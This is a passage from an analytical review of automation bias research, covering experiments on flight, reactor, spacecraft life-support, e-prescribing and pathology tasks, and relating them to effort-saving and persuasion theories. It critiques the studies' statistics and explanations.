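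Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01. Students generally went with whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

An average of zero could hide computer enthusiasts and gauge enthusiasts who cancel each other out, and the individual scores did form two clusters, around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka concludes that some people systematically prefer automated information and others prefer gauges. The size of the clusters suggests something milder. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in six, and the remaining six were ties. Someone who always followed the better source, and sided with the computer in every tie, would score

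(6 − 6 + 6) / 18 = 0.33.

Siding with the gauges in every tie would give −0.33. Many of the students may therefore have favored the gauges only when they had nothing else to decide by, which would be reasonable.

In the flight task, the aid's wrong directives always called for an action, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or something else. Students who followed the aid may just have preferred acting to not acting. So in the other two experiments, Skitka varied which source called for action. Sixty-nine students imagined driving home at night when either the car's computer or its gauges indicated that the engine had no oil pressure and was overheating, or had similar trouble, while the other source showed nothing wrong. Another 61 imagined supervising a nuclear power plant where one source indicated that the reactor core was overheating and the other did not.

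Again there was no overall preference for the computer, with averages of −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor. But students leaned towards whichever source called for action, which these averages don't show. At the power plant, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a problem and −0.38 when the gauges did. The preference for shutting down the reactor was strongest when a mistake could release radioactivity. Drivers preferred to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood, but not in a dangerous one.

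Skitka treats this as a bias towards action, on the grounds that people sometimes acted on the less reliable source. It is not obviously a mistake. Suppose that the computer, which is right 80% of the time, indicates that the reactor is overheating, and that the gauges, which are right 90% of the time, do not. If the two go wrong independently, and overheating was as likely as not beforehand, then the chance that the core really is overheating is

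(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31.

Most people would cut off a few thousand households for some hours to avoid a 31% chance of a radioactive leak. (The chance is lower if overheating is rare, but the students had no information about that.) In the flight task, pressing a button without need seems to have had very little consequence for the student, so some of the 3.92 commission errors may reflect the attitude that pressing does no harm, rather than effort-saving or a special deference to computers.

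Skitka also gave these students personality questionnaires, including one on the need for closure, the desire for any answer over uncertainty. People with a high need for closure might be more likely to accept the computer's answer. In each experiment, one trait correlated weakly with following the computer: closed-mindedness in the airliner task, intolerance of ambiguity in the car task, and preference for order in the power plant task. All three traits are part of the need for closure, but each correlated in only one experiment, and with around ten traits tested each time, an occasional correlation of about .26 is to be expected by chance.

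### Not looking

From the three scenarios, Skitka infers that the students in the flight task failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and discounting what they saw. Skitka argues that a person who regards computers as inherently more believable should do so on paper too. But people gave the gauge readings their proper weight when finding them took no effort, so the students probably never found them in the flight task.

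This is decent evidence against a general prejudice in favour of computers, but weaker evidence about what happened in the flight task. The scenarios gave the gauge reading and the exact reliability of both sources in the same sentence as the choice, so participants didn't have to look at the gauge or remember how reliable it was. Few people who read that one source is right 50% of the time and the other 80% will pick the first. In the flight task, a student with one hand on a joystick and ten seconds to respond might see a gauge in its normal range, fail to recall that gauges are always right, and press the button anyway. Later experiments that recorded what people checked found that some looked at the contrary evidence and still followed wrong advice.

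But if Skitka is right that most of the students didn't look at the gauges, they may have been saving effort, or their attention may have been elsewhere. The aid announced 94 events out of 100, so students soon learned that news appeared at the top left of the screen. A new message also attracts the eye more than a slowly moving pointer does. Between messages, the tracking task needed constant correction. Under these conditions, a student could miss a gauge without deciding, even half-consciously, that it wasn't worth the trouble.

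Skitka leans towards attention as the explanation in the conclusions of the NASA report, which attribute both kinds of error to reduced vigilance and shared responsibility and recommend making automated aids less "psychologically 'loud'". Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also treats attention as central. They found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not prevent it. The aided students had a competing task, but so did the unaided students, who still kept up with the gauges. Competition therefore matters only when people have an aid to leave the gauges to, and the dispute is about why they do so.

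An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing the screen. One change is to make the aid's messages fainter, which leaves the effort of checking a gauge the same. If people then caught more of the aid's mistakes, the problem would have been attention. Another is to hide each gauge behind a key press, which makes checking more work without making the messages more conspicuous. If people were saving effort, they should then check less. Skitka's experiments made neither change, and they measured button presses, tracking and opinions but not where people looked.

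## Fault diagnosis after a night without sleep

Skitka's gauges were in plain view, so a student could read one without leaving a record. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulator that hides its readings. The operator clicks on a reading to see it for ten seconds. The computer logs the clicks, so the researchers know which readings each person opened before accepting an aid's advice.

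In 2011 the group reported an experiment on whether tired people rely more on an automated aid. All three versions of the effort-saving explanation predict that they do, although the cost-benefit version allows an exception when mistakes have serious consequences.

### A life-support system that mostly runs itself

The simulator represents a spacecraft's life support, with separate systems for oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and so on. Normally these run by themselves. Now and then something breaks (a valve leaks, say) and a red alarm comes on. The operator has to work out the cause and pick the right repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected system by hand. If the operator picks the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and the manual control continues until they find the right one. As side tasks, the operator also records the carbon dioxide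 level every minute and confirms the radio link by clicking on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

An automated aid diagnoses the fault. One version leaves the rest of the work to the operator, while the other also carries out the repair and the manual control once the operator agrees to the diagnosis. To check a diagnosis, the operator usually has to open two to four readings. For the most complicated faults, the operator also has to adjust the controls and see what happens.

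Thirty-two engineering students trained for four hours and passed a test. The researchers warned them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and told them to check its diagnoses. Each student then worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly in each session. Near the end of the second session it got one wrong, so 16 students saw the wrong diagnosis during the day and 16 saw it at night.

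| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The sleep-deprived students took three seconds longer, but this is weak evidence of more careful checking because tired people are slow. They also opened more readings, which slowness doesn't explain, and fewer of them made the commission error. The version of the aid they had made no difference to how thoroughly they checked or how many made the error.

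Among the students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, skipped checks explain much of why some followed it. The seven who followed it had opened, on average, 62% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who caught the error had opened all of them. The seven had also been checking less and less as the session went on.

Checking carefully at night took students more effort, by their own ratings, and slowed their responses to the radio icon, one of their two side tasks. They recorded carbon dioxide, the other side task, about as punctually as by day.

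### Protecting the main goal

The Berlin group explained this pattern with the compensatory control model, which the psychologist Robert Hockey published in 1997. As *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes the model, people do well-learned work more or less automatically until they sense that this is no longer enough. They may then put in extra effort to protect the main task. Effort is limited, so the damage appears elsewhere, for example in side tasks, in mood, or in cruder shortcuts on less important work. According to *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making*, people can instead lower the goal or give it up.

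The model fits the results, but it would also have fitted the opposite results. It predicts that tired students will keep checking if they regard it as part of diagnosing the fault, but drop it if they regard it as an optional extra. Hockey and two colleagues had found in 1998 that sleep-deprived operators of a similar system sampled less information while monitoring it, and the Berlin group had thought that tired students might do the same with the aid. The model can't predict anything about automation bias unless researchers first establish where checking ranks among a person's goals.

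The low-motivation version of the effort-saving explanation fits these results least well, because the students found the work harder at night but did more checking. The limited-capacity version can still hold if sleepy students had enough capacity left to check, perhaps because they used less of it on the radio icon. But then a shortage of capacity doesn't explain why alert students checked less.

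The cost-benefit version does better if mistakes are worse for tired people. Otherwise it predicts that they will check less, because tiredness makes a check more unpleasant and probably less accurate without making the aid any worse. Mistakes may well have been worse for them in this simulator, since a wrong repair means more manual control at six in the morning. The Berlin group suggested that sleepy people may take fewer risks, or may check to stay awake. If they were checking to stay awake, the effort was part of the appeal, and none of the three versions allows for that.

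How much can 32 people and one wrong diagnosis show? If sleep loss made no difference, a gap at least as large as seven against one would turn up about four times in a hundred. One more error at night would have raised that to eleven in a hundred. Students who had not lost sleep also vary a good deal from one experiment to the next. In two experiments on the same simulator that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 18 of 42 students followed the first wrong diagnosis they met in one, and 9 of 44 in the other. If the true rate for rested people is nearer the lower figure, about 20%, then the chance of seeing no more than one error among 16 of them is

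0.8^16 + 16 × 0.2 × 0.8^15 = 0.14,

or one in seven, and the night result looks much less remarkable.

The error rates also mix the effect of tiredness with that of earlier experience with the aid. Everyone who saw the aid's wrong diagnosis by day had already spent a night checking the aid carefully and finding it right, while those who saw it at night had first used the aid when alert. The checking figures are more reliable because they compare each student's day with the same student's night, although the change from 92% to 97% is not large.

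### Early mornings, sonar and drones

Someone working at 4 a.m. after 20 hours awake is both short of sleep and at a low point in the body's daily rhythm. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested the effect of the daily rhythm without keeping anyone up in their NASA-funded study, *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. Forty-nine people used the Berlin simulator at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The morning group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen readings more often than the afternoon group. They also took more steps to check the aid's first wrong diagnosis than they had taken to check a correct one, while the afternoon group did not.

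This engagement didn't help the early group find the fault, so it is hard to see how it served them well, as Clegg and colleagues write. Only about 17% of repair orders were right that time, with no significant difference between morning and afternoon. On a later fault, when the aid gave no diagnosis, 66% were right. The participants had trained for well under an hour, so many may have opened the right readings without knowing how to interpret them.

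The early hour did do some harm when the same participants worked on four tasks at once. They noticed fewer of the red warning lights at 5 a.m. (64%) than at 5 p.m. (85%), but only when a steering task was at its hardest. People generally rate watching for those lights as the least important of the four tasks, so this is the kind of neglect Hockey's model predicts.

Trained personnel don't seem to rely more on an aid when they are tired either. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 36 members of the US military awake for about 24 hours and had them search sonar images of the sea floor for threats while an aid circled possible targets. The participants accepted 27% of the aid's wrong cues when fresh, 21% after midnight and 23% the next morning, which is no clear change. Their trust in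 the aid fell, and they became more confident in their own false alarms.

Agreeing with a cue saved people less effort in this experiment, because accepting and rejecting each took one click. The tired sessions always came last, so practice may have hidden some effect of fatigue. People finished the final session in 73 minutes, compared with 103 when fresh, and there is no way to tell how much of that difference came from skill and how much from eagerness to leave.

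Boredom can also tire people. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes a two-hour simulation in which 131 students supervised four drones and confirmed or changed an aid's recommendations. The effort-saving explanation predicts that they would confirm more recommendations as they tired. On the easier task, counting symbols, there was no clear trend. On the harder one, telling enemy tanks from friendly ones, they confirmed fewer as time went on. This doesn't necessarily mean they were checking more, since their accuracy on the tanks was below its starting level for much of the second hour. Wohleber suggests that judging the aid is an extra task, which tired people avoid by ignoring the aid. They may also just have learned how often it was wrong, since for half of them it was right only 60% of the time.

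There is some evidence on the other side. In a 2012 driving simulation that Wohleber cites, tired drivers were more likely to switch on automated driving. But switching on a machine that does the work differs from believing what it reports, and it saves effort much more obviously. None of these experiments found that fatigue made people accept more bad advice.

### Opening every reading and still getting it wrong

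The experiments by Manzey and colleagues raise a harder problem for effort saving, unrelated to sleep. In the first, 42 students had an aid and 14 did not. Over the session, the aided students opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings, but kept opening about 93% of the essential ones. They were most thorough with simple faults (98%) and least thorough with complicated ones (91%). With complicated faults, students whose aid did everything tended to skip adjusting the controls. This looks like sensible economising, which fits both the cost-benefit version and the low-motivation version, since a complicated check takes more thought as well as more time.

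Then the aid misdiagnosed a fault. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students identified that fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult. Eighteen of the 42 aided students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading needed to detect the error.

These 11 pose the same problem for effort saving as the pathologists who dropped their own correct estimates, because they had already done all the checking that the researchers could record. (Researchers have found the same thing among people prescribing medicines by computer.)

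The reply is again that people can look without thinking. A bored student could keep clicking as trained without comparing the numbers with what the diagnosis implied. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and attribute it to attention drifting away from the readings. As evidence, they point out that students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who followed it spent their usual time.

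But that evidence is weaker than it seems, because people naturally look longer at a contradiction once they notice it. The extra time may therefore be a result of noticing rather than its cause. While the aid was still right, the two groups had spent about the same time on each reading. If the students who later erred had already been saving mental effort, some difference should have appeared then.

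The second experiment tested the reply more directly. Eighty-eight students used the version of the aid that did everything. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis, and six of them had not opened everything they needed. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it. Only four of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis had comparable gaps in memory.

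So most of the students who checked fully and still erred seem not to have taken in what was on the screen. They may have been saving themselves the effort of thinking, but three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been far too low. After their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had thought students were unlikely to be reading the evidence to suit the diagnosis, because the students were well trained and the readings were unambiguous. These three errors look very much like that, whether the expectation distorted what the students saw or what they remembered a minute later. The pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that had never appeared may have done something similar.

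The same experiment offers some support for a cost-benefit account of how much people check. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. These students later opened 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for the others, and only 2 of 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of 44. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they didn't check any less. Seeing the aid fail had apparently taught them that checking was worthwhile, and the researchers' warning alone had been less effective. A long run of correct diagnoses did not make people careless. Among students who had not seen the aid fail earlier, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty.

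To account for the students who opened everything, defenders of the effort-saving explanation need a measure of thinking that doesn't depend on the outcome. If they treat following bad advice after a full check as proof that the person didn't think, no result could count against the explanation. Researchers could get such a measure by asking for each reading before the student decides, although the question would probably make students think about readings they would otherwise have glanced at.

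## Electronic prescribing and mental load

The Berlin students had to check diagnoses while keeping up with side tasks, so a shortage of attention could explain some of their errors. A group at Macquarie University in Sydney ran an experiment without side tasks. Medical students prescribed for one simulated patient at a time, and a log recorded which medicines they looked up. The group published the results in three papers. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reported the errors, a 2018 paper by Lyell, Magrabi and Enrico Coiera dealt with mental load, and *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) examined how students checked.

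### Nine patients and a drug handbook

The 120 participants were students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities, and each received two cinema vouchers. In each of nine cases, the student read a short patient history and had to enter the medicines on a list, leaving out any that would be dangerous. Each list contained one dangerous medicine. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

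In three cases, the computer gave no alerts. In another three, it gave a correct alert when the student entered the dangerous medicine. In the last three, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false one for a safe medicine. In these cases, a student could make an omission error by prescribing the dangerous medicine, a commission error by withholding the safe one, or both.

Students could look up any medicine in the Australian Medicines Handbook, which was accessible from both the prescribing screen and the alerts. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check and believe the handbook if it differed from an alert.

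The simple cases had three medicines and three other facts about the patient, such as allergies or test results. The complex cases had eight medicines and nine other facts. A third set was like the simple cases, except that the computer interrupted students while they were reading the handbook and made them calculate a dose, which meant holding three pieces of information in mind.

There was no time limit. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple case and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one.

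### Wrong alerts, simple and complex cases

| Share of students who erred | Simple | Simple, interrupted | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine: no alerts | 46% | 55% | 48% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine: correct alerts | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine: wrong alerts | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Withheld a safe medicine: no alerts | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Withheld a safe medicine: correct alerts | 4% | 1% | 10% |
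| Withheld a safe medicine: wrong alerts | 69% | 59% | 64% |

Across all cases, students without alerts missed the danger 49.1% of the time. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, and wrong alerts raised it to 77.8%. Students withheld a safe medicine 7.4% of the time without alerts and 64.3% of the time with wrong ones. Neither complexity nor interruptions made the bias worse.

The limited-capacity version predicts more bias as load rises, so this result counts against it, but perhaps not by much. Students without alerts missed about as many dangers in complex cases as in simple ones, and Lyell and colleagues suspect that the complex cases were not hard enough, though the students did find them significantly more demanding. Lyell and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Goddard and colleagues, in which difficult cases lowered general practitioners' accuracy without the aid but did not increase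 their commission errors.

Students who relied on the alerts were not necessarily being foolish. Suppose both kinds of error matter equally. Per 100 cases, students made about 56.5 errors without alerts, 13.6 with correct alerts and 142.1 with wrong ones (a case can contain two errors). If a share p of cases has correct alerts, having them breaks even when

13.6p + 142.1(1 − p) = 56.5, so p = 0.67.

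The alerts would therefore reduce errors if they were right in more than two-thirds of cases, even if students checked them this badly. In the experiment they were right in only half, but the students had been told that they were highly accurate. A student who believed this had some reason to expect little gain from checking, as the cost-benefit version requires, although students had also been told in the same instructions to check the alerts.

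Some of the omission errors may have had a simpler cause. After a few cases, students could have noticed that every list contained one dangerous medicine and stopped looking once an alert flagged one, even if the alert was false. This would be satisficing in Simon's sense, and it could happen under any level of load. Lyell and colleagues could have tested this explanation with cases in which the computer missed the danger and gave no false alert.

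### A minute with the handbook

In cases where students opened the handbook, they spent an average of 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 26.6% when the alerts were wrong and 18.2% when the alerts were correct. These averages exclude the third of cases in which students did not open it. The percentages may be lower with alerts partly because dealing with an alert adds time to the case, so the same amount of reading takes up a smaller share.

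But the log also recorded which entries students opened. They were significantly less likely to look up the dangerous medicine with wrong alerts than with no alerts. When correct alerts pointed to that medicine, they looked it up about as often as they did unaided. So the students still checked, but they did so less where the computer gave no warning. This makes sense if they were weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, since a medicine with a warning is more likely to be a problem, or if the alert simply drew their attention.

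Complexity did affect reading. Students spent 33.6% of their time on the handbook in simple cases and 19.5% in complex ones. Multiplying these shares by the median times gives a rough idea of how long they read:

simple case, three medicines: 165 seconds × 0.336 ≈ 55 seconds

complex case, eight medicines: 325 seconds × 0.195 ≈ 63 seconds.

Participants spent about a minute on the handbook with either list, which is about 18 seconds per medicine on the short list and 8 on the long one. Nobody was hurrying them, so it was as if they had a fixed idea of how much reading was enough. They didn't miss more dangers on the long lists, perhaps because they were about as likely to open the relevant entry.

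Students who followed a false alert spent 23.6% of their time reading, compared with 29.7% for those who didn't. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think reduced checking very likely causes errors. They are surely right about students who never opened the relevant entry. The difference in reading time is open to the same doubt as in Berlin, because a student who has found a contradiction will naturally read on, so the extra reading may be a result of finding it.

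About 46% of the students who looked up the medicine named in a false alert still withheld it, even though the handbook contradicted the alert. Students can skim an entry as easily as they can glance at a gauge, and skimming is tempting here because refuting a warning takes careful reading. They have to read the whole entry with the patient's history in mind to establish that the handbook does *not* list the problem.

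Some of these failures had nothing to do with the alerts. Among students who opened the entry for the dangerous medicine, 46% of those given wrong alerts missed the danger, but so did 35% of those without alerts, so many students evidently had trouble applying what they read. The alerts might account for only the 11-point difference, or for somewhat more if the students who looked things up despite having alerts were more careful than the others.

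Poor reading can't explain the errors after false alerts as easily, because students without alerts rarely withheld a safe medicine. The false alerts must have caused most of those errors, but not necessarily by saving students effort. More than half the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. An unsure student may think it safer to leave out a medicine than to prescribe one with a warning attached, much as Skitka's participants preferred to shut down the reactor.

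### The students who found it easy

The 2018 study tested whether students made errors because they were overloaded. Students who made omission errors reported significantly lower cognitive load than those who did not.

If students missed dangers because their working memory was full, those who missed them should have found the task more demanding. They found it less demanding, which fits the low-motivation version much better, since students who put in less effort would find the work easier and miss more. The limited-capacity explanation could still hold if overwhelmed students gave up and found the rest of the task easy, but with no time limit, they could have slowed down instead.

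Still, this is a correlation, and missing the danger could have come first and made the case feel easy, whatever caused the student to miss it. A student who doesn't suspect a danger avoids the work of looking up the medicine, comparing the entry with the patient's other conditions and making a decision.

The commission errors hint at which came first. Students who obeyed false alerts reported about the same load as those who did not, which Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera call curious. If unwillingness to think caused both kinds of error, the difference in load should appear in both. If noticing a problem raises load, the result is less curious, because a false alert presents every student with a problem. One null result can't settle the matter. A better test would randomly give some students a stronger reason to be careful and see whether they reported more load and caught more dangers.

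### One task or several

The experiment also bears on an older view that people rely too much on automation only when they have several things to do at once. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found support for this view in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Their 40 participants monitored an automated system well when they had nothing else to do.

When people also had to steer and manage fuel by hand, how well they caught the system's failures depended on whether its reliability changed. For some people it stayed constant, while for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching substantially fewer failures than those with the changeable one. Both groups had the same tasks, so a heavy workload alone was not enough to produce the problem. Apparently, people with the constant system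 had settled on how much watching it needed, while those with the changeable system had no chance to do so.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the wider literature. They found 890 papers and kept 40, only six of them from health care. They included only studies in which people could check the automation and do the task by hand. When they found bias in single tasks, the work typically involved diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring for one, and the automation's output was hard to verify.

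The two findings are compatible. Watching a gauge takes almost no effort for someone with nothing else to do, but checking a diagnosis still means collecting and comparing several facts. Lyell and Coiera conclude that automation bias is associated with cognitive load and suggest reducing load to prevent it. This goes further than the evidence, because a hard check usually demands more working memory, effort and time at once, so all three versions of the effort-saving explanation predict the pattern. They also compared different tasks from different laboratories, and few of the studies reported whether people with the aid made significantly more errors than people without it. The e-prescribing experiment was a more direct test because it varied the amount to verify within a single task, and it found no effect on the bias.

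There is some evidence that people rely more on an aid when a task is difficult. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a laboratory study in which people categorised shapes, participants sought an aid's help more often on difficult items and were more influenced by it. But this needn't mean they were saving effort, because people who know they are likely to be wrong have good reason to rely on an aid.

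### Ten seconds on the clock

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment partly to test whether hurrying people makes them more prone to accept wrong advice than they already are with plenty of time. Pathology experts estimated tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's figure on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images.

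In a harmful switch, an expert who had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold when working alone followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and in the same number without it. In those cases, the experts' figures were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this gap as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe, but the evidence is weak. With 19 cases on each side and so much variation among them, a gap that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

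A measure of reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, which was statistically significant. The measure is

distance from first estimate to final one / (distance from first to final + distance from final to AI's figure).

If an expert first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30%, the reliance score is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. But an expert who ignores the AI and happens to estimate 10% the second time still gets a positive score, 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, despite moving away from the advice. People's estimates vary each time they make them, and probably vary more when they have ten seconds. So the countdown could have raised the score without making anyone rely more on the AI.

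Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, acknowledge that the measure ignores direction, and add a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure. The AI's figure carried more weight under the countdown, although the expert's first estimate still counted slightly more than the AI's figure. This is better evidence, but the AI's figure and a fresh look at the image both reflect the number of tumour cells, so the two would agree to some extent even if the expert never read the AI's figure. To measure how much the AI changed the final estimates, the researchers would need a group that estimated everything twice without the AI.

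A companion analysis, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found that time pressure weakened the link between how close the AI's figure was to an expert's first estimate and how far the expert followed it. Earlier research is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study that found more dependence on automation under time pressure and a 2022 study that found less. Time pressure leaves less time for checking, but it also makes people's unaided judgment worse, which gives them a good reason to rely on the aid.

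The two-week gap also makes these experts less of a problem for the effort-saving explanation. They had to examine each image again, probably without remembering their first figure, and accepting the AI's figure could save them some of that work.

### Errors with time and attention to spare

People who are unhurried and have only one task still show automation bias, so neither time pressure nor a second task is necessary for overreliance on an aid. This alone doesn't rule out the limited-capacity explanation, which also has to be tested against how the same people perform without the aid. In the e-prescribing experiment, students caught 51% of the dangers with no alerts and 22% with wrong ones. Limited capacity may well explain why they missed about half the dangers unaided, but it doesn't explain why they missed so many more when the computer failed to warn them, unless dealing with one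 false alert used up the capacity they needed for the rest of the list. That is hard to believe, because even interrupting them with a dose calculation had no significant effect.

The same evidence is much weaker against the cost-benefit version. Students with no time limit still have other things to do. The nine cases took around half an hour at the median pace, the vouchers didn't depend on accuracy, and a mistake would not harm a real patient. Unless students cared about getting the answers right, they could expect to gain almost nothing from another minute with the handbook. The low-motivation version therefore also predicts their behaviour, and removing time pressure cannot separate the two.

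If people failed to check mainly because they lacked capacity, giving them more capacity should lead them to check more. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence on this, having measured the workload of 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians on a 100-point questionnaire, with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, average workload fell from 44.4 to 38.4 among the nine senior clinicians and from 51.5 to 45.7 among the seven junior ones. The two falls were almost the same size, though only the junior group's was statistically significant. The senior clinicians used the extra time to verify and criticise the AI's output, while the junior ones tended to use the AI to structure and speed up their analysis. Spare capacity seems to have led to more checking only among people inclined or equipped to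 check. However, this account comes largely from the clinicians' own comments, and the study did not set their workload experimentally.

Being suspicious of advice doesn't always stop people from accepting it either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect AI recommendations less than correct ones on average, yet accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper suggests that the advice may have looked plausible, that accepting it may have saved effort, or that participants may have had no easy way to check it. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied fairly little on AI advice when classifying images. The dermatologists may have been more willing to think, or may just have known enough to disagree. Effort saving convincingly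 explains the nurses' behavior only if they could have looked up the right answer, as the medical students could in the handbook.

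## A dashboard experiment and two theories of persuasion

People may accept bad advice because they are unwilling to examine it or because they don't know enough to see what is wrong with it. By the mid-1980s, social psychologists had built this distinction into two theories of persuasion. The psychologists had speeches and advertisements in mind, but an automated aid's recommendation is also a message that people can accept with or without examining the reasons for it.

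### Two routes to agreement

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, assume that people want to hold correct opinions but differ in how much thought they are willing and able to give to a message. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the arguments and relating them to what one already knows. Suppose the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. Someone who reworks their own tax return under the new rules takes the central route to an opinion, judging the proposal on its merits. The peripheral route is to go by a cue, such as supporting the reform because the Secretary seems credible.

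Which route people take depends on their motivation and ability. They are more motivated when the issue affects them personally, when they feel responsible, or when they have a high need for cognition. They are more able when they know the subject, the message is clear and nothing distracts them. If they have both, their thoughts about the arguments decide whether they agree. If they lack either, they agree only if a cue encourages them to, such as an expert speaker or a long list of arguments. Opinions formed by the central route should last longer and better resist later attempts to change them.

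The model can therefore accommodate both the limited-capacity and the low-motivation versions of effort saving, and Petty and Cacioppo mention "cognitive misers". But they do not define the peripheral route by low effort. In their example, a student who hasn't learned the material for a multiple-choice exam works out which letter is due to come up next. The student may be thinking hard, but not about the question. Similarly, a user who spends ten minutes looking up an AI's accuracy record and then accepts its diagnosis without reading its reasons has put effort into the peripheral route. The user may also be right to do this, since an accuracy record is evidence. Cases like this make it easy to see the appeal of Kruglanski and Thompson's (1999) proposal that persuasion has a single route instead of two.

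The other theory, the heuristic-systematic model, began with an experiment in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980). In it, 207 students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for an unwelcome proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Some students expected to discuss that proposal at a later session, while others expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected to discuss the same proposal were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, regardless of whether the administrator was likeable. The other students were influenced by the administrator's likeability but not by the number of arguments.

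Effort saving predicts this pattern, but the involved students might simply have counted the arguments. Both theories now list the number of arguments as a cue that people can use without reading any of them. The involved students probably did more than count, because Chaiken and Ledgerwood report that these students also recalled more of the arguments. Still, an experiment on AI advice would do better to vary the quality of the reasons rather than their number.

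### Enough confidence to stop

Chaiken's model also includes the sufficiency principle, a rule for when people stop thinking. People want a certain level of confidence in a judgment, and they want more when the judgment matters more to them. They start with easy cues and stop if these give them enough confidence. Otherwise, if they have the capacity, they examine the content until they are confident enough.

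Suppose a recruiter wants to be 90% sure that an applicant is suitable before inviting them to an interview. A program recommends the applicant, and the recruiter believes that its recommendations are right 95% of the time. The recruiter is already confident enough and reads nothing. Then the recruiter learns that the program makes more mistakes than that and lowers the figure to 80%, which leaves a gap of ten points. So the recruiter reads the application. If the recruiter's own reading is right 75% of the time, and errs independently of the program, an application that looks good raises confidence to

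(0.80 × 0.75) / (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25) = 0.92,

which is enough to stop. If the application looks bad, confidence in the recommendation falls to 0.57 and the recruiter has to investigate further.

Raising the desired level of confidence can also open a gap, but only if the new level exceeds the confidence a person already has. A recruiter who is 95% sure the program is right still has no reason to read the application if the confidence she wants rises from 90% to 94%.

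This is close to Simon's satisficing, with a level of confidence in place of the seller's acceptable price. It differs from the cost-benefit version in its predictions about checks that take very little effort. Someone weighing effort against benefits would take a one-second glance to avoid a serious mistake even when already 95% sure, while someone past their desired level of confidence would not. Chaiken and Ledgerwood do say that people balance accuracy against effort, so a defender of the model could reply that the effort of glancing had already lowered or raised the desired level. To rule that out, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how sure they wanted to be.

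An experiment that Maheswaran and Chaiken published in 1991 supports the principle. People who thought their task was important read a message carefully whatever it contained, while those who thought it unimportant did so only when the message clashed with what a cue had led them to expect. If users of an automated aid behave this way, they will pay attention to an absurd recommendation but not to a wrong one that seems plausible.

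### Careful thought that leans towards the cue

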